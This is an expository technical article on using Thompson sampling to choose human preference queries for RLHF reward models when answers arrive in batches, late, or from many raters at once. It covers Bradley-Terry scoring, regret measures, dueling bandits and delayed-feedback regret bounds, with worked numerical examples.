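# Thompson sampling when human preference feedback arrives in batches, late, or from many raters at once

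## Preference queries, reward models and Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling is a method for choosing what to try next when trying an option is the only way to learn its value. It keeps a probability distribution over the options' values, draws one set of values at random from that distribution, and picks the option that would be best if those values were true. W. R. Thompson proposed it in 1933. It has since been used in online advertising and news recommendation, and language-model researchers now use it to choose which model answers people should compare.

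Textbook Thompson sampling updates its distribution after every result. Projects that collect human judgements on language models can rarely do this, because they send hundreds or thousands of comparisons to many people working in parallel, and the answers may take days or weeks to reach the model. A batch is a set of comparisons that are all chosen before any of their answers are used. How much worse Thompson sampling performs with batches and delays depends on the batch size, the length of the delay and how much the questions in a batch overlap.

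Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to fit a reward model, which scores any response to a prompt. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

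### Queries and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference query is a prompt with two candidate responses, from which a rater picks the better one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with an early Anthropic assistant, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful and honest one. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's raters wrote the prompt and also marked how much better their choice was on a four-point scale.

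People disagree about these choices a good deal. Anthropic's own researchers and its crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. So a useful model of the answers has to predict probabilities, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a score r and turns two scores into a choice probability:

P(first beats second) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

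If the first response scores 1.5 and the second 0.5, the gap is 1, and the formula predicts that raters choose the first response 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

Bai and colleagues checked this curve against real choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data followed it closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

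If 73% of raters favour one answer to a query, two independent raters will agree only about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). Agreement was similar in one of the main experiments on Thompson sampling for language models, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues used a simulator in place of human raters, and it gave the same answer twice to a query about 62% of the time on average. They interpret most of this noise as representing differences between people, since one person asked the same thing twice would seldom switch.

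The formula also assumes that each pair of responses has one fixed probability. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) sets out an alternative in which labels change with the rater's state. The bandit methods below mostly keep the assumption of a fixed probability.

### Reward models, priors and posteriors

Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For each comparison, the training penalty is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the Bradley-Terry curve. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen response one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below. Meta built the Llama 2 reward models from a chat model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same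 penalty for the models behind Meta's social chat characters.

Even a well-funded reward model predicts individual choices only moderately well. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with its raters on 63% of held-out helpfulness comparisons. Agreement was 81% on pairs where the rater had marked one response as significantly better, and 55% on pairs marked negligibly better or unsure.

A fitted reward model is a single best guess and does not show which of its scores rest on plenty of evidence and which on almost none. Thompson sampling needs this information, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over reward models before any answers arrive, and uses the answers to update it to a posterior. Each reward model's posterior probability is its prior probability multiplied by the probability that model gave to the answers received, rescaled so that the total across models is one.

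In a simple example, there are only two possible reward models, and each starts with a 50% chance of being right. Model A scores response 1 one point above response 2, and model B scores it one point below. A rater picks response 1. That choice had a probability of 73% under model A and 27% under model B, so model A is now 73% likely to be right. If a second, independent rater also picks response 1, the probability that model A is right rises to 88%.

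No one can do this calculation exactly for a neural network with billions of parameters, so language-model experiments use approximations such as an ensemble, a small set of reward models trained from different starting points.

### Thompson sampling on two arms

The classic setting for Thompson sampling is the multi-armed bandit, named after a slot machine with several levers. Each option is called an arm. In the simplest version, each play of an arm either succeeds or fails, and each arm has a fixed success rate that the player does not know.

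The usual way to express beliefs about such a rate is a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β), and it narrows as the parameters grow. Agrawal and Goyal (2011), in *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem*, set out the algorithm as follows:

1. Give every arm a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely.
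2. For each arm, with S successes and F failures so far, draw a random number from Beta(S + 1, F + 1).
3. Play the arm with the largest number.
4. Add one to that arm's S or F, depending on the result, and go back to step 2.

Suppose arm A has two successes and one failure, and arm B hasn't been tried. The posterior for A is Beta(3, 2), with a mean of 0.6, and the posterior for B is still flat, with a mean of 0.5. Always choosing the arm with the higher mean would select A, but Thompson sampling chooses B 40% of the time, which is the posterior probability that B is better. If B is then played, its chance of being chosen next drops to 20% after a failure or rises to 60% after a success. Exploration fades without a preset schedule because, as evidence builds up, a weak arm's draws are the highest less and less often.

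The main alternative to Thompson sampling is upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rules. These score each arm by its observed success rate plus a bonus that shrinks as the arm is played more, then play the arm with the highest score. A common bonus is √(α ln t / n), where t is the step number, n is the number of times that arm has been played, and α is a constant (not the Beta parameter α).

At a later stage, step 25, arm A has 12 successes in 20 plays and arm B has 2 in 5. With α = 1, A gets 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 and B gets 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20, so the rule plays B. The rule is deterministic, so it would pick B every time it was run on the same data at the same step. Thompson sampling would pick B in about 22 of a hundred runs on these data and A in the rest.

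That difference matters when results are slow. Earlier experiments had found Thompson sampling more robust than other methods to delayed or batched feedback. Agrawal and Goyal suggest that its randomness may be one reason, because a randomised rule is unlikely to keep repeating one early mistake while results are pending.

### Cumulative and simple regret

Bandit researchers score algorithms by regret, of which there are two kinds. Cumulative regret adds up what the player lost along the way. If the best arm has mean μ* and the player chose arm i(t) at step t, then after T steps it is

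R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ_i(t)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

If A's true success rate is 0.6 and B's is 0.4, the five plays of B in the example reduce the expected number of successes by 5 × 0.2 = 1. Agrawal and Goyal proved that when two arms' success rates differ by Δ (here 0.2), the expected cumulative regret of Thompson sampling after T plays is at most of order (ln T)/Δ + 1/Δ³. Doubling T adds only a fixed amount to this logarithmic bound, so the average loss per play goes to zero.

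Simple regret is the shortfall of the arm the player settles on at the end, which is zero for A and 0.2 for B. Shortfalls during learning don't count, so trying a bad arm only uses up a play.

The right measure of regret depends on who answers the queries. Simple regret suits paid raters, because reading poor responses does them no harm and the developer cares about the final model. Cumulative regret fits better when the raters are customers using the product, because each poor response makes the product less useful to them. Dwaracherla and colleagues measured something close to simple regret. At successive stages of learning, they had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and recorded how often the simulator preferred that pick to an ordinary response. Most of the theory concerns cumulative regret, so its bounds do not carry over directly to a labelling project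 with paid raters.

### Dueling bandits and double Thompson sampling

Preference queries do not quite fit the slot-machine model, since a rater reports only which of two responses is better, not how good either one is. They match the dueling bandit problem, in which the player picks two arms at each step and learns which one won. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) gives the usual definition of cumulative regret for this problem, which is the sum of the regret from each comparison. The regret from a comparison is the average, over its two arms, of the best arm's probability of beating that arm minus one half. If the best arm beats X 60% of the time and Y 70% of the time, comparing X with Y adds (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15 to the regret.

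When one arm beats all the others, the only comparison that adds no regret under this definition is that arm against itself, which provides no information.

If win rates are arbitrary, there may be no response that beats all the others, because X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X. Bradley-Terry scores rule out such cycles because they place every response on a single scale. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, allow for cycles and aim for a Copeland winner, an arm that beats the most other arms.

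The algorithm keeps a Beta posterior on the win rate of every pair of arms. To pick the first arm, it samples a win rate for each pair and takes the arm that beats the most others in that sample. To pick the second, it samples every other arm's win rate against the first arm again and takes the highest. The first arm can also be picked second. Its win rate against itself is fixed at one half, so it is picked again when all the other sampled win rates are below one half.

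Wu and Liu want this repetition, since a good algorithm should end up comparing the winner with itself. But the algorithm could get stuck on an arm that isn't the winner, so they guard against this with UCB-style confidence bounds. The first choice excludes arms that are unlikely to win, and the second excludes any arm that almost certainly beats the first. They proved a regret bound of order K² log T for K arms.

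A query that shows the same response twice is useless to a labelling project, so Dwaracherla and colleagues changed the rule. For each prompt, a language model writes 100 candidate responses. The algorithm draws two reward models and takes the response each ranks first. If both rank the same response first, it redraws the second model, up to 30 times. If they still agree, it picks the second response at random from the candidates. This version uses no confidence bounds.

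Redrawing changes which pairs raters see. Suppose the posterior gives three responses a 70%, 20% and 10% chance of being the best. Two independent draws would pick the same response 54% of the time. With redrawing, about 95% of queries include the favourite, and 64% pair it with the runner-up. If the posterior instead gives one response a 99% chance, thirty redraws in a row would all return that response about three-quarters of the time, so most queries would pair the favourite with a randomly chosen rival.

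### Why answers come in batches

Human answers are slow, and a learner that waited for each one would leave both raters and computers idle. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) restrict *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to methods in which the learner is not blocked while it waits for a person, which they consider key to making RLHF practical. Using the answers also takes time. In the cycle that Nie and colleagues describe, each new version of the chat model requires preparing data, training reward models, training the chat model in several stages, and testing it before release to users.

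In Anthropic's 2022 project, crowdworkers received new models roughly once a week during the last phase of data collection, which ran for about five weeks. That phase produced 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 per update, while the simulated experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues updated after every 32 comparisons.

Meta also collected its Llama 2 annotations in weekly batches, for a total of more than 1.4 million comparisons. It kept collecting new ones because the chat model's responses became less like the reward model's training data as the chat model improved, and a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar responses.

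More recent schedules are not always faster. The preference batches that Nie and colleagues report are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, or 25, 31 and 41 days apart. The drift between batches was large. On ready-made conversations, a reward model trained on data up to September correctly predicted 57% of the choices in the October batch, while its successor, whose training data also included that batch, predicted 72%. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports an even longer wait in customer support, where developers took three months to update their models with offline annotation.

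Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, is at the fast end. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a cycle of about five hours from collecting user reactions to releasing a new version of the company's coding model. The company infers approval from what users do next, such as whether they keep an edit, rather than using preference queries. Despite the short cycle, each round uses billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interactions, because the signal is so noisy that training needs large batches to make progress.

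## What changes when the posterior cannot be updated between queries

A project has to choose many queries before it can use the answers to earlier ones, whether it updates its models every five hours or every three months. Batching, delay or concurrent agents can cause this. The three differ in who waits, which answers are available when choosing a query, and whether an agent acts over several steps.

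### Batching, delay and concurrent agents

*Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Desautels, Krause and Burdick, 2012) describes the timing of answers with a function, fb[t]. When an algorithm chooses query t, it can use only the answers to queries 1 through fb[t]. In textbook Thompson sampling, fb[t] = t − 1 because every earlier answer has arrived.

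With batches, the algorithm chooses B queries, waits for all B answers, updates the posterior and repeats. If B is 32, it chooses queries 1 to 32 with no answers and queries 33 to 64 with 32 answers. Raters who finish early may sit idle until the slowest one is done. The definition in *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (Karbasi, Mirrokni and Shadravan, 2021) also allows batches of varying size. The algorithm may look at new contexts, such as prompts, as they arrive, but it cannot use any answer from the current batch.

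When feedback is delayed, the algorithm keeps sending queries while earlier ones are unanswered, so nobody has to wait. If every answer arrives exactly 32 queries late, the algorithm chooses query 33 with only the answer to query 1, and from then on it always lacks the latest 31 answers. With batches of 32, it lacks between 0 and 31 answers, with an average of 15.5.

Raters take varying amounts of time to answer. *Asynchronous Parallel Bayesian Optimisation via Thompson Sampling* (Kandasamy, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2017) considers M workers who each get a new task as soon as they finish the last one. Once all of them are busy, each new task is chosen without the results of the M − 1 tasks still in progress. With three workers, the fourth task goes out after one result, whereas a batch algorithm would wait for all three.

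Concurrent agents are several learners that act in the same environment and pool their data. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) studies agents that each take a series of steps at their own random times and share every observation immediately. Each step determines what an agent can do at the next, so an agent that draws a new sample at every step may keep undoing its own moves. An ordinary preference query doesn't have this problem, because it ends with a single answer. One algorithm that queries a thousand raters therefore faces batching or delay, even though many people are working at once.

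| Arrangement | Who waits | Answers available for query or step t | Steps per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query at a time | The algorithm, after every query | All earlier ones | One |
| Batches of B | The algorithm, after every B queries | All from earlier batches | One |
| Fixed delay of B | Nobody | Those to queries 1 to t − B | One |
| Concurrent agents with live sharing | Nobody | Whatever any agent has observed so far | Often several |

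The categories can overlap. In *Society of Agents* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2022), n agents start each episode (a complete run of steps) together and pool their data when it ends. According to the paper, this is equivalent to one agent that can adapt only once every n episodes, which is a batch of size n.

### Sampling from an outdated posterior

In all these arrangements, Thompson sampling draws from a posterior that leaves out queries still awaiting answers. That posterior is correct for the answers that have arrived, but it uses fewer answers than a sequential algorithm would have by the same query.

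In the two-armed example from the previous section, Thompson sampling chose the untried arm B 40% of the time. Suppose B now fails four times in a row and arm A's record stays the same. A sequential algorithm would lower B's chance of being chosen to 20% after the first failure, then to 11%, 7% and 5%. In a batch, the chance stays at 40% until the batch ends, so a batch of a hundred plays would play B about forty times even if B failed every time.

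*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) shows this loss in a simulation where multiple agents look for the fastest route through a network and update a shared posterior after each round. With more agents, regret per trip fell more slowly as trips accumulated, because agents in the same round could not learn from one another, but it fell faster over time because each round produced more data. So each query is less valuable when sent in parallel, but a project may still learn sooner by sending more of them at once.

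### The argument from randomness

Thompson sampling chooses each option with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being best. This property explains arm B's 40%, and the case for using Thompson sampling under these conditions starts from it. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) states the property as an identity that holds at every step. The identity requires sampling from the exact posterior, so for language models it holds only as closely as the approximation matches that posterior.

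When the posterior can't be updated between queries, ordinary Thompson sampling makes repeated independent draws from the same posterior. In a large batch, each option therefore appears roughly in proportion to its chance of being best. For example, if three options have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, they get about 19, 10 and 3 of 32 plays.

A deterministic rule has no such spread, because it picks the same option until a new answer arrives. Desautels and colleagues note that a plain UCB rule would select the same option up to B times in a batch of B. Chen and colleagues raise the same objection to UCB methods for concurrent agents, which would all follow the same policy because they see the same pooled data.

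This argument applies only to deterministic rules that ignore pending queries, and many such rules can be modified to account for them. In the earlier UCB example, the rule chose arm B over arm A. If it counts each pending play when it computes the exploration bonus but leaves the success rates unchanged, it chooses B five times and then switches to A.

The last premise is that varied queries are more useful than repeated ones, partly because, as Agrawal and Goyal suggested, variety limits the damage from an early mistake.

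Chapelle and Li (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, tested this in a simulation of news recommendation with ten items, some of which were replaced along the way. They varied how often the algorithms received feedback and measured regret after a million steps:

| Steps between updates | UCB regret | Thompson sampling regret | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,145 | 9,105 | 2.65 |
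| 100 | 37,141 | 11,550 | 3.22 |
| 1,000 | 226,220 | 59,256 | 3.82 |

When updates came every thousand steps instead of every step, UCB's regret rose by a factor of 9.4 and Thompson sampling's by a factor of 6.5. This supports the argument, but UCB's regret was already 2.65 times Thompson sampling's with no delay, so only the rise in that ratio from 2.65 to 3.82 is evidence about delay. *Neural Thompson Sampling* (2020) reports a similar pattern with neural networks. When rewards arrived in batches, Thompson sampling lost much less performance than a UCB method built on the same kind of model.

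A bandit algorithm can also randomise its choices without sampling from a posterior. *Old Dog Learns New Tricks* (2019) adds randomness to UCB rules and finds that they match or beat Thompson sampling in ordinary bandit problems. It suggests also using them when rewards are delayed, because it considers randomisation crucial there. If that is right, another randomised method could give a project much of the protection that Thompson sampling does.

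Kandasamy and colleagues argue that Thompson sampling's randomness provides enough variety for parallel queries. When they added an earlier scheme that pushes simultaneous choices apart, it performed about the same as plain Thompson sampling or slightly worse on many problems. But they were searching for the maximum of an unknown function, which usually offers many distinct places to look. When only a few options are plausible, independent draws coincide much more often.

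### A batch of 32 queries

Suppose there is one prompt with three candidate responses, A, B and C, whose posterior chances of being best are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Double Thompson sampling redraws the second response if it matches the first, so after a first draw of A, the second is B with probability 0.3/0.4. Adding up both possible orders gives the probability of each pair:

| Pair | Calculation | Probability | Expected number in 32 |
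|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 × 0.3/0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6/0.7 | 0.707 | 22.6 |
| A and C | 0.6 × 0.1/0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6/0.9 | 0.217 | 6.9 |
| B and C | 0.3 × 0.1/0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3/0.9 | 0.076 | 2.4 |

A batch of 32 therefore contains about 23 comparisons of A with B, 7 of A with C, and 2 of B with C. The redraws shift the comparisons towards weaker responses, so C appears in 29% of the queries even though it has only a 10% chance of being best.

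A deterministic rule that ignores queries in flight would send the same pair 32 times. If that pair were A and B, the batch would contain no direct evidence about C. Thompson sampling uses nine of the 32 queries on C, which seems worthwhile because nine more answers about A and B would add little precision. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 9 percentage points with 23 answers and about 8 with 32.

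The sampled batch is still very repetitive, with about 70% of its queries making the same comparison. Some repetition is useful because raters disagree and one answer says little, but the algorithm can't stop repeating a comparison once it has enough answers. If the first ten answers strongly favoured A over B, a sequential algorithm would lower B's chance of being best and send more comparisons of A with C. In a batch, the remaining comparisons of A with B go out anyway. The draws are independent, so any variety among them comes from chance, and the method doesn't limit the overlap.

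### When every prompt is different

Language-model experiments seldom send the same prompt 32 times, as this example does. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew 32 prompts for each batch and sent one pair of responses per prompt. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used 200,000 unique training prompts in batches of 64, also with one query per prompt.

Asghari and colleagues chose pairs by model disagreement rather than Thompson sampling. For each prompt, a language model writes sixteen responses, and the algorithm picks the two for which an ensemble of 100 reward models disagrees most about the probability that a rater would prefer one to the other. This rule is deterministic once the responses are written, but it produces 64 different queries because each comes from a different prompt. The sampled responses add more variety. The batch therefore avoids the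 most extreme failure in the example, where every query is the same.

Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation gives some idea of how much changing contexts help. It used real ads and page visits with simulated clicks, and updated its model once an hour, after about 13,000 visits. Regret was 3.8% for standard Thompson sampling, 4.1% for the best-tuned UCB rule, 5.0% for a rule that always showed the ad with the highest estimated click rate, and 32% for random choice. Chapelle and Li suggest that the rule with no deliberate exploration did so well because the changing contexts caused some exploration by themselves.

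However, changing contexts do not always prevent delays from hurting UCB. In a separate test on Yahoo's news page, where the users also varied, UCB worked well with short delays but less well with longer ones. Thompson sampling remained competitive at all three delays tested (10, 30 and 60 minutes).

The remaining problem for preference queries is that different prompts can give the reward model the same information. The model generalizes from one prompt to others, so even two queries with no words in common may be redundant. Desautels and colleagues describe the equivalent problem for UCB rules. Forbidding exact repeats doesn't create enough variety, because similar options have similar scores and the rule selects a near-copy instead.

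Thompson sampling can have this problem too. Suppose the posterior contains just two reward models, each with a 50% chance of being right. One scores the longest response to any prompt one point above the shortest, with the rest in between, and the second model reverses the order. For every prompt, double Thompson sampling redraws until it has the top-scoring response from each model, so it always compares the longest response with the shortest. A rule that picks the pair on which the models disagree most would send the same queries.

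All 32 queries in the batch then test whether raters prefer longer responses. If one of the two models is right, it takes about eleven answers on average for either to become more than 99% likely. A sequential algorithm could stop there, but a batched one sends all 32 queries, and most of the last twenty or so are wasted.

Real posteriors contain many more kinds of uncertainty, and separate draws may differ on length for one prompt and on accuracy or tone for another. The variety in a batch therefore depends on the posterior and the prompts. Asghari and colleagues leave the choice of prompts to future work, so their algorithm picks the most informative pair for each prompt without checking whether another query in the batch would provide the same information.

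## How much late answers cost

Until an answer arrives, the algorithm may keep sending poor queries that the answer would have ruled out. The resulting loss depends on how late the answers are and whether late answers differ from early ones.

### Four models of delay

The simplest model is a constant delay, in which every answer arrives after the same number of further queries. A random delay with a finite mean is more realistic, since raters work at different speeds. With heavy-tailed delays, a few are so long that the mean can be infinite even when most answers arrive quickly. Some answers never arrive, for example because a rater skips the query or leaves the project.

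Online advertising has long feedback delays. *Biased Dueling Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Yi, Kang and Li, 2024) cites data from the advertising company Criteo in which 35% of responses arrived within an hour, half took more than a day, and 13% took more than two weeks.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that the key quantity for their algorithms is the largest number of queries in flight at any one time. The four models differ greatly in how many queries are in flight on average:

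| Delay, counted in queries | Median delay | In flight after 10,000 queries | In flight after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Random (geometric) with mean 100 | 69 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy-tailed, exceeding s with probability 1/√s | 4 | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| 10% never arrive and the rest arrive at once | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |

When delays have a finite mean, the peak number of answers in flight grows slowly at most. For independent delays with mean μ, Joulani and colleagues bound the expected peak over n queries by μ + 2 ln n + √(4μ ln n) + 1. With a mean of 100 and 10,000 queries, the bound is about 180. With the heavy-tailed delays or the lost answers in the table, the number in flight keeps growing, even though the typical answer arrives within a few queries.

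### Queueing answers for each arm

Joulani and colleagues give a method for adapting any bandit algorithm that was designed for immediate answers. A wrapper program sits between the algorithm and the raters and keeps a queue of unused answers for each arm:

1. The bandit algorithm picks an arm.
2. If that arm's queue contains an answer, the wrapper passes it on. The algorithm updates its beliefs and picks again, without using a new query.
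3. If the queue is empty, the wrapper keeps playing that arm until an answer about it arrives.
4. Each answer that arrives joins the queue for its arm.

The bandit algorithm runs as if there were no delay. This works because answers about the same arm are interchangeable. If arm B succeeds 40% of the time, a play from last week had the same chance of success as a play today, so the algorithm can learn equally well from either.

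Suppose the wrapper runs Thompson sampling on arms A and B, with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and each answer arrives after 100 further queries. If the first draw favours B, the wrapper plays B 101 times before it gets an answer. The first play would have happened even without the delay, and the other 100 add at most 100 × 0.2 = 20 to the regret. Their answers join B's queue, and the added regret is smaller if the algorithm later uses them instead of playing B again.

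The same reasoning limits the total cost. The wrapper plays each arm more often than the bandit algorithm would have without delay, but the excess is at most the peak number of that arm's queries in flight. If Gᵢ is this peak and Δᵢ is the regret from one play of arm i, then

expected regret with delay ≤ expected regret without delay + Σ Δᵢ E[Gᵢ].

Delay adds a term to the regret instead of multiplying it, because the algorithm wastes some plays while it waits to learn that an arm is poor but only has to learn this once.

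Joulani and colleagues prove a similar bound for a standard UCB rule that uses whatever answers have arrived. For two arms and n plays, the bound is 8 ln n/Δ + 3.5Δ + ΔG. With success rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and 10,000 plays, the bound is 369 without delay. A delay of 100 adds 20, or about 5%, and a delay of 1,000 adds 200. After 100,000 plays, the bound without delay is 461, and a delay of 1,000 still adds 200. Actual regret may be much lower than these upper limits.

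Answers are no longer interchangeable if success rates can change arbitrarily over time, which theorists call the adversarial setting. Last week's answer about B may then be no evidence about B today. Joulani and colleagues deal with this by running several copies of the bandit algorithm, each of which waits for its own answer before it acts again. A constant delay of 99 queries requires 100 copies, and each copy learns from 1% of the queries. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of queries, each copy has a tenth of the usual regret, so together they have ten times as much. Delay therefore multiplies the regret bound in this setting, although Joulani and colleagues did not prove that this is unavoidable.

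With many arms, the added term also depends on the algorithm. *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, 2021) shows that a constant delay d can add regret of order K × d to UCB, where K is the number of arms. UCB keeps playing the arm that looks best, so it may play a bad arm for d steps before the answers lower its estimate, and then do the same with the next arm. Successive elimination plays all the remaining arms in turn and drops those that are clearly worse, so the delay adds to its regret about once instead of once per arm. To collect 50 answers on each of ten arms with a delay of 100, successive elimination needs about 600 steps, while UCB can need 1,500.

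The queues are of little use for most language-model data because they only work if the algorithm repeats queries. When each prompt is used only once, as in Asghari and colleagues' experiments, a queue would almost never contain the answer the algorithm needed next. A reward model can still learn from late answers by generalizing across prompts, but the proof doesn't cover this.

### Thompson sampling with arbitrary delays

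A bound based on queries in flight is far too pessimistic when a few answers are extremely late. Lancewicki and colleagues replace it with one based on quantiles. Let d(q) be the delay within which a fraction q of answers arrive, so that d(0.5) is the median. If delays have nothing to do with the answers, the regret of successive elimination is at most of order

R/q + d(q),

where R is the usual bound without delay. The bound holds for every q, so the most favourable one applies. Roughly speaking, an algorithm that ignored every answer slower than d(q) would still have a fair sample containing a fraction q of the data, and would need 1/q times as many queries to learn the same amount.

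For the heavy-tailed delays in the table, using the median gives 2R + 4. If 10% of answers never arrive and the rest arrive immediately, q = 0.9 gives R/0.9, only 11% more than R. Joulani and colleagues' bound would grow in proportion to the number of queries, because lost answers count as pending forever.

Thompson sampling had no such guarantee until 2022, when an analysis adapted Lancewicki and colleagues' approach to the unmodified algorithm. The analysis allows any distribution of delays, including those with an infinite mean, but assumes that delays are drawn independently of each other and of the answers. As with successive elimination, the regret bound depends on delay only through selected quantiles. In simulations, Thompson sampling had lower regret than several alternatives, including algorithms designed for delay.

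A few raters who take months or never reply should therefore do little harm, as long as most answers arrive promptly and the missing ones are similar to the rest. This guarantee doesn't automatically apply to extensions of Thompson sampling. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (Kher, Do and colleagues, 2026) uses Thompson sampling to choose among classifiers, language models and human labellers when the true labels arrive late, but its regret theorem covers only the case without delay.

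Chapelle and Li's news simulation shows how large the cost can be in practice. Subtracting each algorithm's regret when it updated after every step gives the amount that waiting added:

| Steps between updates | Regret added to UCB | Regret added to Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 550 | 94 |
| 10 | 1,517 | −56 |
| 32 | 4,003 | 346 |
| 100 | 12,996 | 2,445 |
| 316 | 53,542 | 12,489 |
| 1,000 | 202,075 | 50,151 |

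Thompson sampling's regret barely increased with up to 32 steps between updates, and the slight improvement at 10 steps is probably noise. At 100 steps, regret was 27% higher. Beyond that, the added regret grew faster than the interval, increasing about 20-fold between 100 and 1,000 steps.

A likely reason is that the set of arms kept changing. Each step had a one in a thousand chance of replacing a news item, so a run of a million steps had about 1,000 replacements. The algorithm had to learn about each new item from scratch, and the delay added regret each time. With updates every 1,000 steps, the delay added about 50 units of regret per replacement for Thompson sampling and 200 for UCB. A preference project may have similar repeated losses when each new version of the chat model produces unfamiliar responses.

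Early signals can reduce the regret caused by delay. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations on Spotify, where the goal is to increase listening over the next 60 days. Its version of Thompson sampling updates the posterior from the listening observed so far, instead of waiting 60 days for the total. The regret bound improves as early listening becomes a better predictor of the total. Without useful early signals, it is a standard bound for Thompson sampling with delayed feedback. A preference query normally produces a single answer, so it has no obvious equivalent of early listening.

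### Late answers to comparisons

The results above mostly concern arms that receive individual rewards. Yi and colleagues extend the problem to dueling bandits. In their model, the system records a zero until an answer arrives, but a zero also means that the second arm won, so missing answers make the second arm look better than it is.

RUCB-Delay uses the known distribution of delays to correct for answers that haven't arrived yet. Suppose it has compared X with Y 100 times, with X always first, and each answer has had a 60% chance of arriving so far. If people prefer X 70% of the time, the system will have recorded about 42 wins for X. Dividing by all 100 comparisons gives a win rate of 42%, which makes X look worse than Y. RUCB-Delay divides by the 60 answers expected so far, which gives the correct 70%. It then uses upper confidence bounds to find an arm that could plausibly beat all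 the others, and compares that arm with a strong challenger.

The algorithm's regret bound multiplies the main logarithmic term by 1/τ₁², where τ₁ is the probability that an answer arrives within one step. In the paper's experiments, delays were geometric with a mean of 100 steps, so τ₁ was 1% and the multiplier was 10,000. The algorithm still performed well, which suggests the bound is very loose.

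A second algorithm, MRR-DB-Delay, needs to know only the mean delay. It compares all remaining pairs equally often and removes arms that clearly lose. Delay adds a term on the order of the number of arms squared times the mean delay, or roughly 24,000 for 16 arms and a mean delay of 100, ignoring constants.

Yi and colleagues tested the algorithms on six sets of preferences, including tennis results and choices among types of sushi, with up to 200,000 comparisons per run. RUCB-Delay had the lowest regret on five of the six. The original, uncorrected RUCB failed to settle on the best arm on any of the six. This is weak evidence that delay alone makes dueling algorithms fail, because RUCB's counts included comparisons whose answers were still missing. People running a labelling project know which queries are unanswered and can leave them out of the counts.

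*Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that generalize between options, as a reward model does. LDB-DF scores each option by a weighted sum of its features, and NDB-DF uses a neural network. Both discard answers that take more than M steps and assume that the probability ρ of an answer arriving in time is known.

Inverse probability weighting corrects for missing answers by giving more weight to those that arrive. If 80% of answers arrive within M steps (ρ = 0.8), each recorded win for the first option counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 wins, while losses and missing answers count as zero. If people prefer the first option 70% of the time, 100 queries older than M steps produce about 56 recorded wins, which the weighting turns into 70. The correction is too small for queries sent in the last M steps, because their answers have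 had less time to arrive.

With d features and T queries, the regret bound for the linear algorithm is of order (M/ρ) × d√T, leaving out logarithms and a constant for the shape of the choice curve. The deadline M multiplies the rest of the bound, though this may be due to the proof rather than the problem itself. *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (Vernade, Carpentier and colleagues, 2018) studies options with individual rewards and a similar deadline, and in its bound the deadline affects only a smaller, added term.

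In simulations and on 29 tasks of finding a good prompt for a language model, Wang and colleagues' algorithms had lower regret than versions that left out pending answers or filled them in with the model's own predictions. The gain over leaving out pending answers is a little puzzling, because the delay in this setting is unrelated to the answer. The answers that have arrived are therefore already a fair sample and shouldn't need reweighting.

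Neither paper uses posterior sampling. Yi and colleagues use confidence bounds and elimination. Wang and colleagues pick the first option by its estimated score and the second by an upper confidence bound. Vernade and colleagues propose a variant inspired by Thompson sampling, but they prove a regret bound only for their UCB algorithm.

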